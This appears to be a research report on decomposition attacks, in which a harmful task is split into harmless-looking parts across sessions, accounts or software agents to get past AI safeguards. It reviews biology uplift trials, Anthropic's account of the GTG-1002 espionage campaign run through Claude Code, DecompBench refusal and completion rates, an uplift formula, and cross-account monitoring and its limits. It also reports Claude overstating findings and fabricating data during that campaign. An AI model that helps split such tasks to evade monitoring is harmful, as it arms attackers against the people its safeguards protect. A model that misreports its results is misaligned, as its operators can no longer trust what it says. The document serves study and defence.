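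This changes how difficult the handwork looks. Twelve people succeeded at the bench, which is 21% if 56 had a workable plan but 41% if only 29 did. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also have been the more capable participants, in which case 41% overstates how often the rest would have succeeded with a workable plan.

Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong advice about the choice. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is reasonable because better advice would have prevented many of the early failures, even if the participants had learned nothing more. But the prediction depends on models being given the whole problem, which doesn't happen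 when an attacker asks for the parts separately.

### Novices with models on computer-based tasks

In the same month as the laboratory results, Zhang and colleagues reported a much larger effect on biology tasks that people did entirely on a computer. They used eight sets of tasks and gave people up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written questions over two months, alternating between having access to language models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding and agent tasks, usually one each. The participants were novices in biology, but some already had experience testing or prompting language models.

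The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for the controls (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% for the controls and just over 17% for the novices with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large gain, although the novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong on average.

Models helped on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology design task, the controls scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. Everyone doing this task had received the main published paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues think the models had less to add because participants could read that paper instead of searching for sources. The result is less certain because something was accidentally left out of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused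 to help.

Four sets had expert scores for comparison, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. In virology troubleshooting, for example, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without models 5.1%. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

However, the comparison favored the novices, who had ample time and several models to consult. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models or ask colleagues. The scores show that a novice with models can match or beat an unaided expert on some tests, but not that the novice could do the expert's job or would still score higher if the expert had models too.

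### When the person makes the answer worse

Models often did better by themselves than novices did with their help. The table gives four of the tests.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

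The first two figures for models alone appear to come from the best model on each test. A person without an answer key can't be sure of picking that model, so a fair comparison would show a slightly smaller gap. Still, participants had access to better answers than the ones they submitted.

Of the participants with access to models, 83.1% tried to verify answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Yet participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking helps only if the person can tell which of two answers is right, and many of these participants evidently couldn't.

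People with models were also too confident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the controls. Someone combining the parts of a split task has to decide which ones to check again, and a person who is certain of a wrong answer has no reason to check it.

On Humanity's Last Exam, people using models outscored the best model working alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is most useful on open-ended problems. But the researchers stopped collecting data early because a few participants had found some of the exam questions posted in full online. People could also search the web and ask follow-up questions, whereas the models answered each question in a single response. A person can clearly add something, but this result is weak evidence of how much.

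A person may limit an attack's success even more when the task is split across sessions. In this study, deferring to the model worked because each model had read the whole question and could give a complete answer. An attacker who asks for the parts separately has no complete answer to defer to. The least skilled people would lose the strategy that worked best for participants, unless they had a helper model combine the parts, as in Brown and colleagues' test.

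The study also shows that participants had little need to split questions in 2025. Among those with models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. That figure is based on what people wrote about their experience, not on a count of refusals, so it may miss some refusals. Safeguards have changed since then. For instance, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research. A novice in the same study today might meet more refusals and so have more reason to split a question.

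Zhang and colleagues think plausible but misleading answers might stop a determined novice more effectively than refusals, which prompt people to try another way. Their findings on overconfidence support this. But such answers would also mislead honest users with the same gaps in their knowledge.

### Why the two trials differ

The two trials seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things.

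| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose methods and materials, then carry out the work by hand | Answer questions, write code or complete a design |
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, of whom 47 could program |
| Model access | Leading models from three companies, without safety classifiers | Several leading models, with safeguards in place |
| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
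| Main outcome | Completion of all three core tasks | Accuracy across eight sets of tasks |
| Main result | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | About 17% with models, 5% without |

Both groups used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory participants faced fewer safeguards, so model access can't explain the gap. The laboratory participants also had far more time, so total time doesn't explain it either. But a failed experiment may take days to repeat, while a person answering a question can revise the answer in minutes.

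The outcome measures explain some of the difference between the computer-based results and the laboratory trial. Five of the eight computer-based sets offered answers to choose from, as Brown and colleagues' test did, so people did not have to produce their own. The laboratory trial did not, and its main measure gave credit only for completing all three core tasks. Only nine people in the trial did so, which would have made even a real benefit hard to detect.

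The ratios also exaggerate the gap because the computer-based estimate of 4.16 compares odds, while the laboratory estimate of 1.4 compares probabilities. In the cell-growing task, success rose from 55.3% to 68.8%, which is 1.25 times the probability but about 1.8 times the odds. The computer-based effect is still larger on either measure.

The need for physical skill probably explains much of what remains, but the DNA task suggests it doesn't explain everything. Most of the people who requested materials for that task and failed had already made a wrong decision at a step they could have done on a computer. Molecular biology was also the only subject in which experts without models stayed ahead of novices with them. Both results are consistent with mid-2025 models being less reliable in this area and novices being unable to make up for it.

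In the computer-based study, by far the largest difference was on a coding task, where people with models scored 77.8% and controls scored 16.7%. The participants could already program in Python, so they had some ability to use and check the model's code. This is only one task, and the study didn't include non-programmers for comparison, but it suggests that "novice" is too broad, because a person can know nothing about the subject of a task and still have the skill to use the answer.

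### What Anthropic's tests add about experts

No experts used models in either trial. Most of the available evidence on experts who use models comes from developers, and until recently there was very little of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with a human trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards.

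Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests at its release in June 2026, includes several exercises with scientists. In one, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over a control group of non-experts, but a comparison of seven people with three is too small to show how large the uplift was. "Non-expert" also seems to mean something different here, because these participants knew far more science than the novices in the laboratory trial, even if they had no background in weapons.

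According to the card, the model's performance on scientific tasks rose with the user's expertise. This supports the view that experts get more from a model than novices do, but it doesn't show that experts gain more uplift, since they start from a higher baseline.

Another exercise tested how much specialist knowledge a person needs when the model is strong. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

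In September 2026, Anthropic reported a similar exercise with five biologists and the newer Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists did slightly better overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists were still better at details, such as noticing a trade-off between two parts of the design that the model had not pointed out. Whoever combines the parts of a split task has to make the same kind of check, because parts that are sound on their own can interfere with each other.

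With so few teams, the difference between the two exercises could easily be due to chance. Every team also had a biologist with a doctorate and a partner skilled with models. The exercises suggest that a trained scientist with a strong model can often manage without a specialist. They don't show what someone with no scientific training could do, and the person joining the answers in a splitting attack may have no partner with the skills they lack.

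### Errors that users catch or pass on

Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and reassure people that practical obstacles were not a problem, but readily revised a plan when someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors forward, including quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. This difference between users matters whenever a person combines the answers.

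Anthropic also had some of its own science and engineering fellows try the model. They found it helpful for sorting good options from bad ones, but they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful information. Reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the procedures and practical planning. The fellows used a version of the model without refusal training. An attacker who has to leave out context to avoid a refusal would find it harder to frame the questions.

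The June card reports that testers found Mythos 5 gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantity in independent sessions. It also presented numbers with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them. According to Anthropic, the only way to tell the difference was to work the number out again independently.

The restaurant customer could therefore ask about the same batch of sauce twice and get two different times. The customer would then know that at least one was wrong, but not which one.

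### Novices and well-resourced teams in the risk assessments

Anthropic assesses help for people with basic technical training separately from help for well-resourced teams. As a precaution, it treats its Mythos models as capable of giving the first group significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, though it acknowledges that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the models reach that level. Anthropic considers the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, limited for actors who otherwise lack the ability, but it is uncertain about this too.

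Well-resourced teams raise a different concern because they already have people who can check and combine a model's answers. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most forms of world-class expertise but could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon and materially raise its chances of success.

Less specialised teams were less successful. In a separate June trial, each of five three-person teams included a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of a hypothetical plan, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. The teams may also have overrated the uplift. In the laboratory trial, participants with access to models rated them less helpful after several weeks of trying to make the advice work.

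These assessments depend on few people. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR points out that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three judging the model's help in chemistry. Two of those three rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4. That could mean that the model is good at some problems and useless at others, or that the experts used it differently, but three ratings are too few to tell which.

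Larger trials with experts would help, but they are hard to organise. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Expert teams are harder to recruit than students. Success is also harder to define when the task is original research, because there is no established procedure to compare the result with.

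## When software agents carry the work from one part to the next

In the trials, people read a model's answers and decided what to do with them. An attacker can give much of that job to software. A program sends out the parts of a task, stores the results, and adds the relevant ones to the next request. The guarded model doesn't have to receive the whole task in one prompt, and no person has to piece the results together.

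Sometimes nobody writes a combined answer. Suppose the restaurant lets software agents run its ordering system and stove, and a shared file gives the batch size as 5 litres. One agent reads the file and orders the tomatoes. Another, in a new conversation, reads the same file and sets the timer to 50 minutes. Neither agent has the full recipe, but their actions together produce the sauce.

The quantities and the time match because both agents took the batch size from the same file. The customer's two sets of notes had no such link. This still depends on each agent reading the file correctly. If the second agent misreads 5 litres as 2, it sets the time to 20 minutes, and the sauce comes out thin.

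### The campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case of this kind. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

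The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The table shows who did what, according to the company.

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the targets | People |
| Dividing the operation into separate technical tasks | Claude, inside the operators' framework |
| Carrying out the tasks | Other instances of Claude, mostly with existing open-source tools |
| Keeping track of progress and joining results across sessions | The framework, with notes that Claude wrote |
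| Approving the move from exploring a network to breaking in | People |
| Approving the use of stolen login details | People |
| Deciding which stolen data to take and keep | People, after Claude had sorted it |

Each task looked legitimate on its own. But a model with safeguards also divided the work, so splitting alone could not have hidden the operation's purpose. The operators combined the decomposition attack with deception, misleading Claude about why they wanted the work done.

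An attacker who splits a task across sessions by hand has to remember what each conversation produced. In this case, Claude kept structured notes on what it had found and done, so the operators could resume after an interruption or hand the work to a colleague. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term use.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. These figures measure effort rather than skill. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Those minutes included the decision to go ahead with a break-in, which may have needed more judgment than the hours of work before it. The estimate also seems to leave out building the framework, because the company lists only starting campaigns and approving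 important steps as human work.

Anthropic says Claude also "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to validate every claimed result carefully, according to Anthropic, which calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The second error is harder to catch, because anyone can test a login, but recognising that a supposed secret is already public takes some knowledge of the target.

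### Doubts about the account

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations use to check whether the same attackers have reached them. He also suggests that Claude's false reports of success may explain why so few of the intrusions worked. CyberScoop quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the missing indicators and said that the techniques were all off the shelf.

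Others questioned Anthropic's motives. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Meta competes with Anthropic, so LeCun also had an interest in the matter.

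Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is compatible with Anthropic's description of the division of labour, because the company says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and put its own development work into connecting them. The lack of outside evidence is a bigger problem, because the 80–90% estimate comes from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which only Anthropic can examine. The company also can't see what the operators did outside Claude, so it may have underestimated the human share.

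The International AI Safety Report mentioned the estimate in February 2026 but said that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. In research settings, such systems lost track of where they were in an operation and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. A framework that keeps records helps a system keep track of an operation but does less to help it recover from errors, which may be one reason the operators stayed involved.

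### A test in which the environment holds the result

DecompBench, the set of 253 harmful agent tasks by Kothamasu and colleagues, shows more clearly how separate actions combine. They released it in June 2026 and later added results for newer models. The tasks take place in a simulated workplace with a database, a code repository, a file store and a chat system, and each task involves an average of 2.6 of these services.

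An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, split each task into three to nine subtasks, with a mean of six. The agent under test received them one at a time, and the researchers cleared the conversation after each one to imitate an attacker who uses separate accounts. Work could therefore carry over from one subtask to the next only through files, database entries or other parts of the workplace.

Kothamasu and colleagues checked whether the subtasks were harmless in isolation by giving all 1,522 to three classifiers known as guard models. The guard models had not been used to build the tasks, and they received each subtask without the other subtasks or the original request. On average, they labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks harmless. One person also labelled a random sample of 150 subtasks and agreed with the guard models on 94.7–98.7% of them.

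These percentages leave between 41 and 53 flagged subtasks, depending on the guard model. If each belonged to a different task, between 16% and 21% of the tasks would contain a flagged subtask. The subtasks depend on one another, so a filter that blocks one can stop the whole task. The share of harmless subtasks therefore makes the split tasks look harder to detect than they are.

### What counts as success

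A task counts as a success only if the agent passes all of its checkpoints, about four per task. Three quarters of the checkpoints are fixed rules that examine the workplace after the agent has finished, such as whether a database contains a certain entry. For the rest, GPT-4o judges either the agent's output or the record of its actions. Humans checked 150 of these judgments and agreed with 91% of them.

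When an attack succeeds in DecompBench, the harmful change has already happened by the end of the test, and the attacker doesn't need to understand or do anything further. In a jailbreak test, a judge reads an answer that somebody would still have to use. However, DecompBench's simulated workplace apparently has no security staff who might notice the change and reverse it.

The table gives the results for the seven agents. The figures for GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B are averages of three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run.

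| Model | Refused the whole task | Refused any subtask | Completed the whole task | Completed the split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

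Splitting removed most of the refusals for every model. When a split task still failed, it was usually because the agent had made a mistake. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of the failures.

Surprisingly, the strongest models did worse than smaller ones from the same developers. Claude Opus 5 refused more of the split tasks than Claude Haiku 4.5, but that explains only part of the difference. Of the tasks each model did not refuse, Opus 5 completed 50% and Haiku 4.5 completed 73%. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' records and attributed the failures to overthinking. Another possible explanation is that the models quietly left out steps they distrusted, which would look like a lack of ability because the test counts only explicit refusals.

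### What the split itself contributes

Kothamasu and colleagues also tested a small Llama model without refusal training, to confirm that an attacker would need a stronger one. It completed none of the 253 tasks, though it didn't refuse any. But they gave it only whole tasks, not subtasks, so its failure doesn't show that a weak model would fail if someone had divided the work for it.

The results for Qwen3-Coder-30B suggest that splitting a task makes the work easier. The model refused fairly few of the whole tasks, so its ability can be separated from its refusals. It completed 21% of the whole tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 33% of the split ones. Some of that gain may come from differences between the tasks it refused and those it attempted. Still, a list of steps in a workable order probably helped, as it would help a person.

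GPT-4o wrote those lists using only the harmful task and a description of the workplace. The researchers wrote one set of instructions for GPT-4o and used it for all 253 tasks. An attacker with access to such a splitter would not need to know how to divide any of them.

### Skill that comes with the software

Whoever builds a framework decides how it divides work, what information each step needs, where it stores results and when it needs a person's approval. Anyone with a copy of the software can reuse these decisions, while on the other routes each attacker has to make many of them. A copied reconstruction prompt also lets people reuse someone else's decisions, but a framework acts on the answers as well as getting them.

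Cybercriminals have long reused other people's skill in this way. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how early hackers built their own tools and later ones bought them. The tools were hard to use, so people began selling help with configuring and running them. Sellers then found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together as a service. As a result, employees with almost no technical skill could run some kinds of crime.

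Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated now works the way GTG-1002 did, and that publicly available AI agent frameworks reproduce much of what that group built for itself. In one case, a single politically motivated attacker targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14.

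A separate espionage group in the same report saved its target lists and standing instructions between sessions, so each session could continue from the last. Two of its members were undergraduates but hardly novices, since they were studying computing and communications and one had interned at a security company.

The pattern also appears outside hacking. Some political propaganda groups reused the same instruction files across hundreds of sessions. The files kept the content consistent, so the people producing it didn't have to coordinate or even know one another. One operator was preparing a course to teach the method.

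A broader analysis of Anthropic's data gives some support to the idea that a framework can substitute for technical skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 used 30 known attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but scored 100. They attribute its score to how the group linked the techniques together.

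They also found that the attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will work, so this doesn't show that unskilled attackers succeed as often as skilled ones. Anthropic also chose the accounts, judged the attackers' skill and designed the score.

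Hughes and colleagues, however, found little sign that AI tools had lowered the skill barrier when they studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminals' underground forums and chat channels. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI programming assistants, which mostly helped people who already had skills. The paper treats a complete "gang in a box" that a buyer could simply switch on as possible but not yet real.

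These findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic says it selected its most notable cases, while forum posts show what ordinary users do. The forum study also excludes state groups and serious organised crime, and its data end before most of the cases in Anthropic's September report. Its result on scripts fits the argument about frameworks, since a ready-made script also lets a beginner use someone else's skill. That result suggests that beginners want software that does the job for them more than they want a teacher.

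None of these sources can show how well the same people would have done without the software. Finding out would take a comparison like the one in the laboratory trial, with one group doing a harmless task using a framework and another doing it with ordinary tools.

### Where an operator still needs to know something

In the cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, people still chose the targets, decided how to make money from what they found, and reviewed the results. Criminals and spies may keep these decisions because they want control over their own operations, so the cases don't show that software couldn't have made them. Choosing an aim may take little expertise, since anyone can name a company to attack. Judging which of its files are valuable, or which steps are too risky, is harder.

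Software can do some of the checking. One criminal group in the report had its system retest each finding and keep only those that worked. The attacker who pursued 42 organisations had several AI models check one another's findings. Retesting is reliable where a quick test gives a clear answer, as with a login. Asking another model is less reliable, because different models can make the same mistake.

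In one DecompBench task, an agent had to collect a piece of information from one simulated employee and use it to approach the next. It misread a reply and passed on the wrong value. Every later step used that value and achieved nothing, yet the agent reported success throughout. The researchers caught the failure because they had a list of the changes that a successful attack would make. To catch the same failure, an attacker would have to know what those changes were and where to look for them.

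Kothamasu and colleagues examined 198 failures by GPT-5-mini and found that 57% first went wrong in the last third of the subtasks, 28% in the first third and 15% in the middle. A competent operator might rescue many of the late failures by finding and redoing the faulty step, since most of the work was already done. DecompBench did not include such an operator, so it may underestimate what an expert could achieve with the same agent.

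Anthropic's cases also suggest that automating more of an attack doesn't necessarily make it more harmful. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. Those attackers may have been more skilled, or may just have had more valuable targets, and Anthropic doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The company says automation mainly makes attacks faster and cheaper, so attackers can pursue targets that weren't worth the effort before.

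Running many agents can also make an attacker easier to detect. At its busiest, GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests, often several a second, and Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually triggered detection. A person who asks six questions over a week produces much less activity to notice. An operator may therefore need some judgment about how much to automate, although the framework's builder could also make that decision.

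An agent that changes a file can read it back to see whether the change worked, but this kind of check is harder to build into physical work. In the restaurant's kitchen, somebody still has to check how thick the sauce is, unless there is a sensor to measure it.

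## How the choice of combiner changes an uplift estimate

No published trial appears to have had people join the parts of a split task, so anyone who wants to estimate the uplift has to put it together from separate measurements. A simple formula shows where each one belongs:

uplift = s × q × c × e − b

The table explains the letters, using the restaurant customer who wants the house sauce.

| Letter | Meaning | In the sauce example |
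|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that the safeguards let every needed part through | The assistant answers both questions |
| q | Chance that the answers are right | The quantities and the simmering time are each correct |
| c | Chance that the combiner joins the answers correctly | The customer notices that one answer is for 2 litres and the other for 5 |
| e | Chance that someone carries out the result successfully | The sauce thickens without burning |
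| b | Chance of success by the best alternative | The customer makes an equally good sauce from a cookbook |

The guarded model and its provider largely determine s and q. The other three depend on the attacker and any helper model they can run, so the same answers can give two attackers very different uplift.

In single-prompt reconstruction, c is 1 because the attacker receives one complete answer. The model can still join the fragments incorrectly, but that makes the answer wrong, so the mistake lowers q as part of the jailbreak tax.

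### Three cases with invented numbers

The inputs in this table are inventions that show how the formula behaves. They don't describe any real task.

| Attacker and route | s | q | c | e | Chance with the model | b | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, one prompt | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Novice, separate sessions | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
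| Expert, separate sessions | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.367 | 0.33 | 0.037 |

The novice who uses one prompt rarely gets past the safeguards. If the same novice splits the task across separate sessions, the model nearly always answers. The answers are also slightly better because they avoid the jailbreak tax, the loss of quality that a jailbreak causes, but the novice combines them correctly only one time in ten. The expert gets the same answers and combines them correctly far more often, but would have succeeded a third of the time without the model.

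The expert gains the most in absolute terms, 3.7 percentage points compared with 0.6 for the novice in separate sessions. But the model makes that novice 3.8 times as likely to succeed, and the expert only 1.1 times as likely. A report that gives only the absolute gain or only the ratio can therefore make either group look like the main concern.

The number of people in each group also matters. Suppose 100 experts and 10,000 novices try the task in separate sessions. Without the model, 33 experts and 20 novices succeed. With it, about 37 experts and 77 novices do. The model adds about 4 successes among the experts and 57 among the novices, although each expert's chance of success rises by more. With these inputs, novices account for most of the additional successes whenever they outnumber experts by more than about 6.6 to 1. This comparison treats every success as equally harmful, which is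 doubtful, since an expert may attempt something more ambitious.

### What a working jailbreak is worth to each attacker

The novice who used one prompt gained little only because s was so low. If that novice had a copied prompt that worked 90% of the time, the uplift would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 − 0.002 = 0.07. This is about 12 times what the novice gains from separate sessions, because the model now joins the pieces.

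With the invented inputs, a single prompt is the novice's better route once its chance of working, s, rises above about 0.1. For the expert, who joins answers well, a single prompt is better than separate sessions only if it works more than three quarters of the time. A filter that stops 19 of every 20 jailbreaks therefore removes the novice's best route but hinders the expert very little.

### How fragile the estimates are

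The expert's uplift is the small difference between 0.367 and 0.33. If the expert joined the answers correctly 70% of the time instead of 80%, the uplift would be −0.009, and the model would seem to reduce the attacker's chances. Few tests could reliably distinguish 70% from 80%. The novice's estimate stays positive over a wide range of c, but it is also sensitive. Doubling c from 0.1 to 0.2 more than doubles the uplift, from 0.006 to 0.013.

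A trial could avoid these problems by measuring the final success rates directly, but it would need thousands of participants. For an 80% chance of detecting the expert's gain at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,600 experts in each group. Detecting the novice's gain in separate sessions would take about 2,400 people in each group. The largest public laboratory trial had 153 participants in total. Evaluators will probably keep measuring the factors one at a time, so they need to know how the factors affect one another.

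### The factors are not independent

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded. For example, q must be the chance that the answers are right when the attacker asked in a way that got past the safeguards. An evaluator who measures q with clear, complete questions will overestimate it, because an attacker may have to leave out context to avoid a refusal.

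Splitting a task into more parts can lower the chance that all of them get through. If each part has an independent 95% chance, all of them get through 74% of the time with six parts and 36% of the time with twenty. The combiner also has more answers to reconcile, though smaller questions may be easier for the model to answer correctly.

Published results suggest very different values of s. On the biology questions that Brown and colleagues wrote, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts. If a task needed six such answers and the refusals were independent, GPT-5 would answer all six only about 1% of the time. The attack still scored 45.3%, partly because the questions were multiple-choice. On DecompBench's agent tasks, GPT-5 refused at least one part 9.1% of the time, which gives an s of about 0.91. The invented value of 0.9 is therefore realistic for the agent tasks but much too high for the biology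 questions.

People who are good at joining answers also tend to be good at carrying out the result. Suppose a group is half novices and half experts, as defined in the table. The average of c is 0.45 and the average of e is 0.35, so their product is 0.158. But the true average of c × e is 0.245, so multiplying the averages would underestimate this part of the calculation by more than a third. Calculating the result separately for novices and experts avoids the error.

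The last term causes a different problem. Subtracting all of b implies that an attacker gives up after a refusal, when in practice the attacker can turn to the alternative. If everyone who meets a refusal does so, the formula becomes:

uplift = s × (q × c × e − b)

With this correction, the expert's uplift rises from 0.037 to 0.070, while the novice's uplift in separate sessions stays at about 0.006. It matters most for people with a good alternative. The correction applies to refusals because the attacker knows about them at once, whereas the attacker may not discover a wrong answer until the time or materials have run out.

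### Monitoring across sessions

Classifiers that check one conversation at a time mainly affect s for single-prompt reconstruction, because separate sessions each contain little for them to detect. Brown and colleagues measured detection with AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. A standard safety classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

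Stateful monitoring kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. The smaller classifier, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the attacks, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger model seems better at recognising a pattern across several prompts, although two classifiers are a small sample.

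An AUC of 0.86 doesn't convert directly into a value of s, because the provider still has to decide how suspicious a user must be before it blocks them. Most users are honest, so a monitor that catches most harmful cases can still raise mostly false alarms. When one prompt in 100 was harmful and the monitor was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, only 13% of its flags were correct, compared with 1.5% for checking prompts one at a time. A flag also lowers s only if it comes before the attacker has the last part they need.

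Some of the same researchers later tested a monitor that doesn't need to link each person's requests to one account. The monitor, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), groups similar requests from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model. It caught split attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that examined one conversation at a time, with almost no added delay for about 99% of traffic. The advantage narrowed as honest traffic grew.

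The researchers also spent two months attacking their own monitor. To their surprise, it caught ordinary jailbreaks as well, because attackers reused versions of the same attack on several accounts. The monitor may also help detect copied reconstruction prompts, which would reach a provider from many accounts in similar wording. If so, a provider could notice a privately shared prompt without waiting for a report.

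### Why requests don't show who pools the answers

Monitoring across accounts has a limit that better classifiers can't remove, because the same requests can come from unrelated users or from one person. For example, three accounts might ask the cooking assistant about tomato quantities, simmering times and when to add vinegar. They may belong to three cooks with separate interests, or to one customer who is collecting the restaurant's recipe.

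Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that a service cannot tell these situations apart using only the requests. The requests are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on them must make the same decisions. Risk scores, summaries and draft answers don't help, because the service computes them from those requests.

To test the practical effect, the researchers built 91 programming tasks and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code that the attacks needed. They considered a defence usable if it blocked at most 1% of those requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. They compared ten policies, including having no defence, and none stopped the attacks within these limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded within two.

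One of the ten policies had perfect information about which piece each request would supply. When it kept a single record for all users, it could stop every attack, but only by blocking 22–25% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests and stopped no attacks that came through unconnected accounts. The policy lacked information about who received the answers, so a better understanding of the requests would not have helped it.

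These results look worse for defenders than those of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, whose method was among the ten. Sun and colleagues adapted that method for their test, and it stopped nothing within the limits on false blocks. The difference probably comes largely from the honest traffic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid their attacks among general programming and web tasks, while Sun and colleagues added many honest users who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. The second condition is harder for defenders, and nobody outside the providers knows how common it is. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data don't show who pools answers or which accounts belong together. Their tasks and many of their harmless requests were also synthetic.

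The proof doesn't apply if the provider has other information or can limit what people do with the answers. Sun and colleagues name several remedies:

- **Evidence about who is asking:** reliable identity linkage, reputation, payment records, and credentials that confirm something about a user without revealing their identity.
- **Evidence about what happens to the answers:** trusted reports of outcomes, or records of who receives them.
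- **Limits on use:** rate limits, permissions restricted to a particular purpose, restricted tools, closed environments for running code, and controlled release of answers.

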